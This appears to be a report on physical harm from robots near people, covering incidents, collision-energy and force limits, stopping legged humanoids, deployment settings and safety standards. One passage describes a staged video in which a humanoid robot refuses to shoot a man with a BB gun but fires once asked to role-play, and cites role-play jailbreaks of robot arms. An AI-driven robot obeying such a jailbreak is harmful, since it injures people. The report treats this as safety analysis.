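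In Moscow in 2022, a chess-playing robot arm broke a boy's finger during a game. Sergey Lazarev, president of the Moscow Chess Federation, told the news agency TASS that the boy had hurried his move without giving the robot time to respond. That would explain why his hand was in the way, but not why the gripper closed hard enough to break his finger. Holding a chess piece takes very little force, so a physical limit on the grip could have prevented the fracture whether or not the robot recognised the hand.

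Wheeled robots can hurt people simply by running into them. The AI Incident Database lists a case in which a security robot rolled over a child in a shopping mall in July 2016. This kind of accident could happen if a robot wrongly predicted that a child would be outside its path, but the listing alone does not show whether such an error caused this collision.

### Allegations and videos with an uncertain origin

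A whistleblower at Figure AI, a US company that develops humanoid robots, alleged that its robots were strong enough to crush a human skull. According to Futurism, he also claimed that one had malfunctioned and punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a deep gash in the steel door. Figure AI said it had dismissed him for poor performance and called his allegations falsehoods.

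If the claim about the refrigerator is true, the robot threw a sudden punch that it was not supposed to throw, which is the kind of accident Koren and colleagues warned about. The claim does not involve an injury or suggest that an attacker was responsible. The damaged door could confirm that a collision happened, but finding the cause would require a record of the robot's commands.

A staged video from late 2025 shows a man asking a humanoid robot to shoot him with a BB gun. The robot refuses, but fires when he asks it to play the role of a robot that wants to shoot him. Similar role-play jailbreaks worked on robot arms in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, so this one is plausible, but the video is weak evidence for it. Its makers chose what to show, and viewers cannot tell whether the language model or a person with a remote control fired the gun. The man also set up the shot himself,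 so even a genuine recording would not show that an outsider could do this to someone else's robot.

Another video closely resembles the 2021 handshake example. Infobae describes a customer in an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia, who shook hands with an employee and then offered his hand to a robot. The robot did not raise its hand, so the man pushed its shoulder. Seconds later, it took up a fighting stance and moved toward him, kicking and swinging its arms, until two employees held it back.

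The push came first, so the robot may have been stepping to regain its balance rather than misreading a handshake. Someone could also have started a fighting routine as a joke, and some viewers commented that the scene was just a show. Infobae also describes a humanoid that hit several workers, supposedly on its first day in a job. Nobody has identified the model or issued an official statement, so the video adds little evidence.

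Even a clear recording from a reputable event may not show why a robot acted as it did. At IROS 2026, a robotics conference, a G1 in boxing gloves kicked a small hopping drone out of the demonstration area. Libero's *Il calcio improvviso e il drone che vola via* notes that the footage does not show whether an operator ordered the kick, the robot's software selected it, or its balance system produced it as a reflex. Neither manufacturer had commented.

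### Whether an attack on a model has injured anyone

None of these reports attributes an injury to an adversarial attack on a robot's model. The BB gun video comes closest, but it is staged and its origin is uncertain. The hackers who shouted abuse through people's vacuum cleaners are not known to have injured anyone or fooled a learned model.

These are only about a dozen publicised cases, so they cannot rule out injuries from adversarial attacks. They do suggest that people planning a robot show have more immediate problems than such attacks. In Xiangyang, Chengdu and Urumqi, the robots performed without a physical barrier between them and the audience. A barrier would help whether an attacker, an operator or a routine caused the movement.

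An undetected attack could have caused either kick. Two months before the Xiangyang kick and eight months before the one in Xinjiang, researchers published the wireless flaw that gave intruders full control of a G1. Nothing suggests that anyone used it in either case, but staff could mistake an intruder's command for a colleague pressing the wrong button.

An investigator trying to determine whether an intruder or an operator's mistake caused a robot's kick would need time-stamped records of the operator's commands, the sensor readings, the model's output and the motor commands. A kick with no matching command from the remote control would suggest that the software or an intruder caused it. If the sensor readings also showed an implausible movement by a person nearby, the investigator would have reason to look for an adversarial attack. Ordinary tracking errors can produce similar readings,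 so even complete logs might not be conclusive.

### Why the reports do not give a rate

Humanoids hit people in at least seven reported cases between November 2025 and October 2026: the museum, the four other shows, the fall in February and the copying test. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many hours robots spent near people. SOL's *Robô humanoide atinge menina no rosto na China* (2026) gives only an estimate by analysts that about 15,000 humanoids were installed worldwide in 2025, more than 85% of them in China.

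If 15,000 robots each performed for one hour a week, they would perform for 780,000 hours a year, and seven blows would be about one per 110,000 hours. If they each worked near people for eight hours a day, the rate would be about one per 6 million hours. The true number of blows is also unknown. If only one in ten became public, both rates would be ten times as high.

A serious injury can easily stay out of the news. The girl in Xiangyang lost four teeth in November 2025, but her case drew wide attention only in August 2026, during a dispute over compensation. The milder kick in Xinjiang had an eye-catching video and reached foreign media within days. TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026) appeared two days after the kick. Public shows also attract people with cameras, so the reports probably cover a larger share of the injuries there than of those in private homes. The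 lack of reported home injuries among the humanoid cases is therefore weak evidence that these robots are safe at home.

Factory accidents can be better documented than those in public places. Infobae reports that at Tesla's plant in Austin, Texas, a robot that moved aluminium parts pinned an engineer and dug its metal claws into his back and arm. An official report found that someone had forgotten to switch off one of three robots. In China, experts quoted in 中国新闻周刊 have suggested requiring accident reports for robots in shopping centres, tourist sites and schools. Without this requirement, a venue can settle privately with an injured visitor, and other venues may learn nothing from the accident.

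Incident databases can't make up for missing reports, and they can introduce errors of their own. The OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026) is dated August 2026, but the Xiangyang kick happened in November 2025, so anyone counting accidents by entry date would put it in the wrong year. The entry also refers to the robot's "autonomous or semi-autonomous behavior", while the museum says an operator was controlling it. A researcher relying on that description could mistake an operator's error for a failure of artificial intelligence.

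It is not always clear which incidents to count. In Macau in March 2026, a humanoid robot that a tutoring centre was using for publicity frightened a woman in her seventies, who argued with it, felt unwell and went to hospital. According to SOL, police told the news agency Lusa that the robot had not touched her and that an employee had been operating it. Whether a database would include this case depends on whether it counts hospital visits or only physical blows.

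## Which deployments make a failure most harmful

A humanoid robot's spinning kick hurts nobody in an empty hall but can knock out a child's teeth next to a kindergarten class, even if the learned model is the same in both places. Most of the factors that determine the harm lie outside the model, so an operator can reduce the danger without knowing whether an attack, an intruder or an ordinary mistake would cause the wrong movement.

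### What determines the harm

A limb with mass *m* and speed *v* has kinetic energy ½mv². Doubling the mass doubles the energy, while doubling the speed quadruples it, so slowing a robot down usually helps more than making it lighter.

A tool changes how that energy reaches the body. In *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) explain that a needle causes sharp pain while a foam ball with the same energy causes little or none, because the needle concentrates the pressure. A knife tip of one square millimetre applies 100 times the pressure of a robot's padded hand pressing on one square centimetre of skin with the same force.

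Speed and distance also determine whether a person can get out of the way. A fist moving at 5 metres per second covers half a metre in a tenth of a second, which is faster than most people can react. An arm moving at 0.25 metres per second takes two seconds to cover the same distance, which is long enough for a healthy adult to step back, but not for a patient in bed or someone standing against a wall.

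Some jobs require force, such as lifting a patient or restraining an intruder, and a limit low enough to prevent injury may make those jobs impossible. The number of robots matters too, because robots that share software or a server can share a fault. Finally, something outside the learned model may stop the movement before it reaches anyone. A rough formula combines these factors:

expected harm = n · p · r · (1 − b) · s

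Here *n* is the number of encounters in a year, *p* is the chance of a dangerous movement in each, *r* is the chance that someone is within reach, *b* is the chance that an outside limit stops the movement, and *s* is the severity of the injury. If a barrier reduces *r* from 50% to 1%, the expected harm falls by 98% without any change in the model's reliability.

Designers alone can't control *r*, because people decide how close to get. Children ran toward a humanoid during the sports day in Xinjiang, and a man got a nosebleed after trying to hold up a falling Unitree G1. *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, by Prather of the standards organisation ASTM, lists untrained users and emotional influence among the risks that existing standards overlook. People may try to hug or shake hands with a robot that looks like a person, which they wouldn't do with a factory arm.

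*Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) sorts 126 recorded events involving people and humanoids into twelve types. Falls onto a person were the most common (18 events), followed by blows from an arm or torso (15), movements caused by perception errors (13) and crushing or pinching during a handover (12). A swinging leg hit someone in ten events, and the robot startled someone in eight. These counts are not rates, but they show that both trust and fear can lead to accidents. Someone taking an object from a robot has to trust it enough to put a hand near its gripper, and a startled person may stumble without being touched.

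### Three kinds of physical limit

Industrial robots already work next to people under three kinds of physical limit. The simplest is a monitored stop. When a sensor detects a person in the robot's area, the robot stops but keeps its motors powered, and a separate monitor cuts the power if it moves. This works well for a robot that can wait until the person leaves, but not for one that has to move while a person is close, for example to shake hands.

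#### Keeping a distance

Speed and separation monitoring lets the robot continue working while a person is far enough away. The required distance depends on how far the person could walk before the robot has stopped. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, apply the standard formula for placing a sensor to a G1 humanoid that moves small cubes:

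S = K · T + C

*K* is the person's assumed speed, 1.6 metres per second for walking and 2 for a reaching hand. *T* is the time the machine takes to stop once the person is detected, and *C* allows for how far a hand or arm can reach past the sensor before being detected.

Detecting the person and sending the stop command takes about a tenth of a second, and the robot then needs 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stop. At the slowest, this totals 1.1 seconds, in which a walking person covers 1.76 metres. If the sensor detects objects 30 mm wide, *C* adds 13 cm, bringing the distance to about 1.9 metres. The robot's workspace was only 3 by 1.5 metres. If the robot were also walking toward the person at half a metre per second, the distance could increase to 2.4 metres.

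Few shops or living rooms have that much free space around a robot. When a sensor stops the robot too often, developers are also tempted to replace it with something more permissive. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tried a rule-based monitor in a cluttered factory workspace, found that it raised too many false alarms, and replaced it with a learned one. A learned monitor can make the robot more useful, but it may also have some of the weaknesses that a physical limit is supposed to protect against.

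#### Limiting the force of contact

Of the three methods, only power and force limiting allows a moving robot to touch a person. ISO/TS 15066, the technical specification that *ANNIE* used to define dangerous movements, gives a maximum force for each part of the body. An engineer then converts that force into a speed.

The specification treats the body part as a spring with stiffness *k*. Pressing on it with the maximum force *F* stores an energy of F²/(2k), as *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) explains. The robot must not transfer more energy than this in a collision. If m<sub>R</sub> is the part of the robot's mass that takes part in the collision and m<sub>H</sub> is the equivalent mass of the person, Zanella and colleagues derive the highest permitted speed:

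v<sub>max</sub> = (F / √k) · √(1/m<sub>R</sub> + 1/m<sub>H</sub>)

For contacts shorter than half a second, the specification allows at least twice the force, because tissue tolerates a brief load better than a lasting one. Doubling the force doubles the permitted speed and quadruples the energy. The force, stiffness and mass values below come from *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023). The last two columns follow from the formulas, using twice the listed force and an arm with an effective mass of 2 kg:

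| Body region | Maximum force, lasting contact | Stiffness | Effective mass of the person | Energy limit, brief contact | Speed limit for the arm, brief contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | 150 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 0.23 J | 0.57 m/s |
| Face | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 0.11 J | 0.40 m/s |
| Chest | 140 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 1.57 J | 1.28 m/s |

A robot arm that moves slowly enough for contact with an adult's chest may be three times too fast for contact with a face. The robot must either detect which part of the body it might hit or always stay below the lowest speed limit.

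These speeds also assume that the person can recoil. If someone's head is against a wall, it can't move with the blow, so more of the energy goes into compressing the tissue. Zanella and colleagues recommend a stricter calculation for this case that the specification does not explicitly include. For a brief contact between the 2 kg arm and the face, this calculation lowers the speed limit from 0.40 to 0.34 metres per second. The reduction is much larger for a heavy robot, because a person who can recoil absorbs only a small part of its energy.

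#### Adults only

The force values are based partly on a study at the University of Mainz in which researchers pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure began to hurt. Pain starts before injury, so Zanella and colleagues consider these thresholds a cautious limit. But the study did not include children, and results from healthy adults are of little use for judging what force is safe for people with fragile bones.

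The specification's limits are now in an annex to ISO 10218-2, the standard for industrial robot applications. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) describes the people allowed near these robots as "working adults" and labels the annex informative, meaning it gives guidance, not requirements.

A manufacturer could choose lower limits for other people, though it would have to guess how much lower. If a child's face tolerated half as much force as an adult's and had the same stiffness and mass, the permitted energy would fall to a quarter and the arm's speed limit from 0.40 to 0.20 metres per second. Data on older people are uncertain even where they exist. *A Concise Overview of Safety Aspects in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) cites a finding that impact tests on the bodies of older donors estimate injury risk much less precisely than tests on the bodies of younger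 donors.

### Why cutting power makes a legged robot fall

An emergency stop on a factory machine usually cuts the power. The machine brakes or coasts to a standstill and stays there. A legged robot stands only because its motors keep correcting its balance.

A standing humanoid behaves much like a pole balanced on its end. If its centre of mass is 70 cm above the ground, an uncorrected small lean grows about tenfold in 0.8 seconds, so a lean of 3 degrees becomes 30 degrees. Without power, the knees can also buckle, which speeds up the fall.

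The robot therefore has to stop under its own control. With both feet on the ground, it can slow down quickly. If one foot is in the air when the stop command arrives, the robot must first place that foot where it can support the robot's weight. Ding and colleagues note that stopping too abruptly can push the robot past the point where it can recover.

Researchers interrupted the G1's connection to the safety controller in four different ways, three times each, and the robot came to a stable standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. Twelve successes are encouraging, but the true rate of falls could still be as high as about 22%. For comparison, a pair of monitored switches that cut a machine's power has an estimated dangerous failure rate of about one per 690 million hours. Nobody has established such a rate for a humanoid's balancing software, and the G1's computer is not built to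 the standard required of safety equipment. An intruder who controlled that computer might also be able to prevent it from carrying out the stop command.

Researchers are trying to predict whether a robot can still stop. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) presents a monitor that warns when a humanoid is about to reach a position and speed from which it could not stop without falling. The researchers have used it on a real G1. In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026), software decides whether to attempt a stop or make a controlled fall, since trying to stay upright during a fast run can end worse. A simulated G1 stopped successfully from 96.4% of 179,650 starting positions taken from unfamiliar recorded movements and failed from about 6,500.

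Such software could prevent many falls, but it is also learned, so it does not set a limit independent of the learned model. A controlled fall protects bystanders only if the robot detects where they are and has room to fall away from them.

### A light arm, a kick and a fall

A worked example shows how much the three movements differ. The light arm has an effective mass of 2 kg and moves at 1 metre per second. The humanoid weighs 35 kg and is 1.3 metres tall, roughly the size of a G1. Its kicking leg has an effective mass of 4 kg and moves at 5 metres per second. When the humanoid falls, its centre of mass drops from 70 cm to 10 cm above the floor, releasing 35 × 9.81 × 0.6 ≈ 206 joules.

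The arm and the kick hit a person who can recoil, so only part of the energy compresses the tissue. For the fall, the person is lying on the floor and can't recoil, and the example assumes the worst case, in which all the energy goes into the person's body. These are calculated values based on the stated assumptions, not measurements:

| Movement | Energy of the robot | Energy into an adult's face | Compared with the face limit of 0.11 J | Energy into an adult's chest | Compared with the chest limit of 1.57 J |
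|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light arm | 1 J | 0.7 J | 6 times | 1 J | 0.6 times |
| Kick | 50 J | 26 J | 230 times | 45 J | 29 times |
| Fall | 206 J | up to 206 J | up to 1,800 times | up to 206 J | up to 130 times |

The arm carries about as much energy as a 100-gram apple dropped from one metre. The arm's speed would be acceptable against the chest but too high for the face. The kick is comparable to a 5 kg weight dropped from the same height. At half the speed, the kick would have a quarter of the energy but would still be far above the face limit.

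These multiples compare the blow with the level at which pain begins, so a kick at 230 times the limit does not cause 230 times the injury. Zanella and colleagues note that accurate thresholds for mild injuries are largely unavailable, because most of the data come from dead bodies, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents. The Xiangyang injury is an example of what a humanoid's kick can do to a child's face, although nobody has published the kick's speed.

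Height matters as much as tolerance. A kick that would hit an adult in the stomach or thigh can hit a five-year-old in the mouth. If the robot falls, however, it may hit a standing child before it has gained much speed. A robot that topples stiffly onto a child 1.1 metres tall will have released only about 37 joules when its top reaches the child's head. A toddler sitting on the floor could be hit with much more energy. In either case, the robot's own parts and the floor would absorb some of the energy.

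Heavy wheeled robots can be dangerous even at walking pace. *Intelligent Collision Management in Dynamic Environments for Human-Centered Robots* (2017) describes tests in which a 200 kg robot drove into a child dummy fixed to a wall at 2 and 6 km/h. The energies were about 31 and 278 joules, so at the higher speed the robot carried more energy than the falling humanoid. A fall after the collision may do more harm than the collision itself. Other crash tests with service robots and small vehicles, cited in *A Concise Overview of Safety Aspects in Human-Robot Interaction*, predicted severe head injuries when the person then fell to the ground. An initial impact with acceptable force could therefore still lead to a serious injury for someone with poor balance.

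### Six settings compared

The last column of this table is a judgement about the harm from one wrong movement, not about how often it happens:

| Setting | Who is close | What increases the harm | Whether stopping is safe | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhibitions and shows | Crowds, often with children | Kicks, fast arms and falls | Not always for a legged robot | High, but low behind a barrier |
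| Homes | Children and frail people, for many hours | Knives, hot drinks and no staff | Usually for a wheeled robot, less so for a legged one | High for a humanoid, low for a small vacuum cleaner |
| Hospitals and care | Patients who may be unable to move away | Lifting and close contact | Not while the robot is holding someone | High |
| Shops and restaurants | Customers and staff in narrow spaces | Hot food and loaded trays | Usually for a wheeled robot | Low to moderate |
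| Pavements | Pedestrians, including people with poor sight or balance | Heavy robots, falls and traffic | Usually, but not on a road crossing | Moderate, or high near traffic |
| Security work | Suspects and innocent passers-by | Force may be part of the job | The robot may fail at its job | Very high if it may use force |

#### Exhibitions and shops

Exhibition organizers have more ways to protect visitors than people running most other settings, because a show rarely requires contact with the robot. A barrier has to keep visitors farther away than the robot can kick, fall or walk before staff stop it. Visitors who want a handshake could shake a slow, light robot arm on a fixed base.

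Li and colleagues argue that each ability added to a robot gives it more ways to cause harm. A museum guide robot that can only talk may insult visitors but can't hit them. A venue that wants a robot to answer questions could therefore buy one without arms.

Shops and restaurants have little room for barriers, but most of their work doesn't require a robot with legs. A wheeled robot can carry plates at low speed and stop when someone steps in front of it. The food may be more dangerous than the robot, since a sudden stop can spill hot soup on a child. Covered containers and gentle braking would prevent some of these burns without any change to the AI model.

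#### Homes

In a home, a person may be asleep, crawling or leaning on furniture when the robot makes a mistake. No employee is there to press a stop button, and a frail person living alone may not be able to call for help. The robot also works around knives and stoves, and may need to use them.

The danger depends heavily on the kind of robot, and also on how many are in use. A robot vacuum might trip someone, while a falling humanoid can injure a toddler even if its arms are limited to a gentle force. If home humanoids become as common as vacuum cleaners, one shared fault could affect far more than the estimated 15,000 humanoids installed worldwide in 2025.

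#### Hospitals and care

Care work involves vulnerable people and can require a lot of force. Lifting a 70 kg patient takes about 690 newtons, almost five times the force limit for an adult's chest. A simple force limit set at that level would prevent the lift, while one high enough to allow it would also allow a dangerous squeeze.

Pressure is a better basis for a limit here. If the robot spreads the 690 newtons over 500 square centimetres, the average pressure is 1.4 newtons per square centimetre. A padded sling or wide arms could keep it that low, but if a finger were pinched or a hand slipped, the force would fall on a smaller area. If an alarm stops the robot during the lift, the robot must keep holding the patient. A robot that carries linen or medicine avoids these problems and can usually stop safely.

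#### Pavements

*Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) describes tests of robots for a library, a pedestrian underpass and a park. The underpass robot detected obstacles, stopped at the top of a staircase and halted immediately when a tester pressed its emergency button. The library robot, Pepper, also passed the button test. Its bumpers were an important protection, so the testers drove it into instruments that imitate human tissue at 0.3 metres per second. A 30 kg robot moving at that speed has about 1.4 joules of kinetic energy.

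The park robot detected a standing child but missed the thin metal leg of a charcoal grill, so it might also miss a walking stick. On a pavement, even a gentle push can make someone fall or step into the road, so the robot would need to move slowly and have bumpers as well as a camera. Stopping is usually the right response to uncertainty, but not when the robot is halfway across a road.

### When force is part of the job

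A security robot can make two opposite errors. It can attack an innocent person or, like the robot guard imagined by Koren and colleagues, fail to act against a real attacker. They suggest that people may give dangerous jobs to robots to spare human workers from injury. This is a good reason to use robot guards, but not necessarily to let them hit anyone.

Most people a robot guard meets are harmless, so even a small error rate is serious. Suppose a group of robots has 100,000 encounters a year, ten of them with violent intruders. The robots recognise nine of the ten and mistake one innocent person in a thousand for an attacker. They would use force against nine intruders and about 100 innocent people. Even with an error rate of one in 10,000, they would use force against slightly more innocent people than intruders.

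An attacker could also cause the first error on purpose by making the robot attack somebody else. The usual limits on force offer little protection, because a robot that can't exceed 65 newtons against a face or 140 against a chest would fight poorly. Raising the limits would make the robot more dangerous if an intruder took it over.

A robot guard that can only observe, speak and call a person avoids most of this problem. It can still fail to act, but the harm is limited to what an earlier alarm might have prevented. A second camera or a door sensor could raise that alarm even if somebody fools the robot. The case for giving a robot the ability to use force at ordinary premises seems weak. The case would be stronger for a robot that protects people from immediate violence, but it would need far lower error rates than the laboratory tests suggest.

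### What the rules cover

ISO 10218-2 sets detailed requirements for industrial robots. Its 2025 edition added cybersecurity requirements and dropped the term "collaborative robot", because whether people can safely work next to a robot depends on the whole application, including the tool and the workpiece. But according to ISO, the standard does not apply to service robots, consumer products, healthcare, law enforcement or places where the public has access, so it covers none of the six settings in the table.

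ISO 10218-1, which covers the robot itself, allows mechanical, electro-mechanical and software-based limits on movement, according to iTeh Standards' *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1*. Mechanical stops protect better against a remote intruder, who might switch off a software limit but could not remove a physical stop.

ISO 13482 is the standard for non-medical service robots in homes and commercial use, and the closest match for a robot in a shop or living room. The first edition dates from 2014. The second, which ISO still listed as a final draft in June 2026, covers physical contact between people and robots and adds information on the reliability of safety functions.

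Legged robots fit poorly into these standards. IEEE (2025), an international engineering association, reports that most existing standards are written for robots that are fixed in place or stay upright without active control. A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to cover industrial robots that have to balance. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, gives a three-year timeline from July 2025, which would end in mid-2028.

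Even the finished standard would not have covered the Xiangyang show. ISO limits the draft to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. The draft also does not cover robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator. A separate part on how companies should install and use these robots is still to come. In another early draft, which collects requirements common to industrial and service robots, ISO acknowledges that people of any age or ability may use service robots.

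#### The EU Machinery Regulation

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, binds manufacturers that sell machines in the EU. It requires them to protect safety-critical software and data from accidental or deliberate corruption, and to build machines that collect evidence of interventions in that software.

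This would help against an intruder who switches off a speed limit, and the evidence could help investigators after an injury. A printed patch or an altered gesture, however, misleads the model without changing any software. Such attacks could fall under another part of the regulation, which requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties. Manufacturers and courts will have to work out which attacks are foreseeable, and published laboratory attacks make it harder to claim that a similar attack was unforeseeable.

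Neither requirement sets a maximum force for a child's face. A catalogue entry from ISS, Serbia's standards institute, links the new draft of ISO 13482 to the regulation but does not mark it as harmonised. A manufacturer can rely on a harmonised standard to show that it has met EU law. If the standard is not harmonised, the manufacturer has to justify its limits in some other way.

### Deploying under strict limits or waiting

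The case for deploying now is strongest for slow, light robots that can stop without falling. These physical traits reduce the harm from a wrong movement whatever caused it, so a restaurant can use a robot to carry plates before anyone has solved adversarial attacks. Testers can also measure force and stopping distance, but they can't prove that a learned model will never make a mistake. Waiting can harm people if they continue to do work that injures them, or if they are frail and go without help that a simple robot could safely provide.

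The case for waiting is strongest for humanoids that walk freely among the public. They have no certified way to stop, and the standard being written for them excludes public places. Even with strict limits on its arms, a 35 kg humanoid could still hurt someone by falling on them. A humanoid slow enough to be safe near children may be too slow to do much useful work, which would put commercial pressure on companies to loosen the limits.

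A single deployment date for all robots therefore makes little sense. Operators could use wheeled robots with independent speed and force limits in shops now, and keep humanoids that perform for audiences behind barriers. Before operators use a humanoid in homes or care, tests should show that it can stop or fall without hurting a child or a frail adult. The tests should reflect how people actually lean on robots, grab them and get in their way, and would have to use dummies instead of people until the robot passed.
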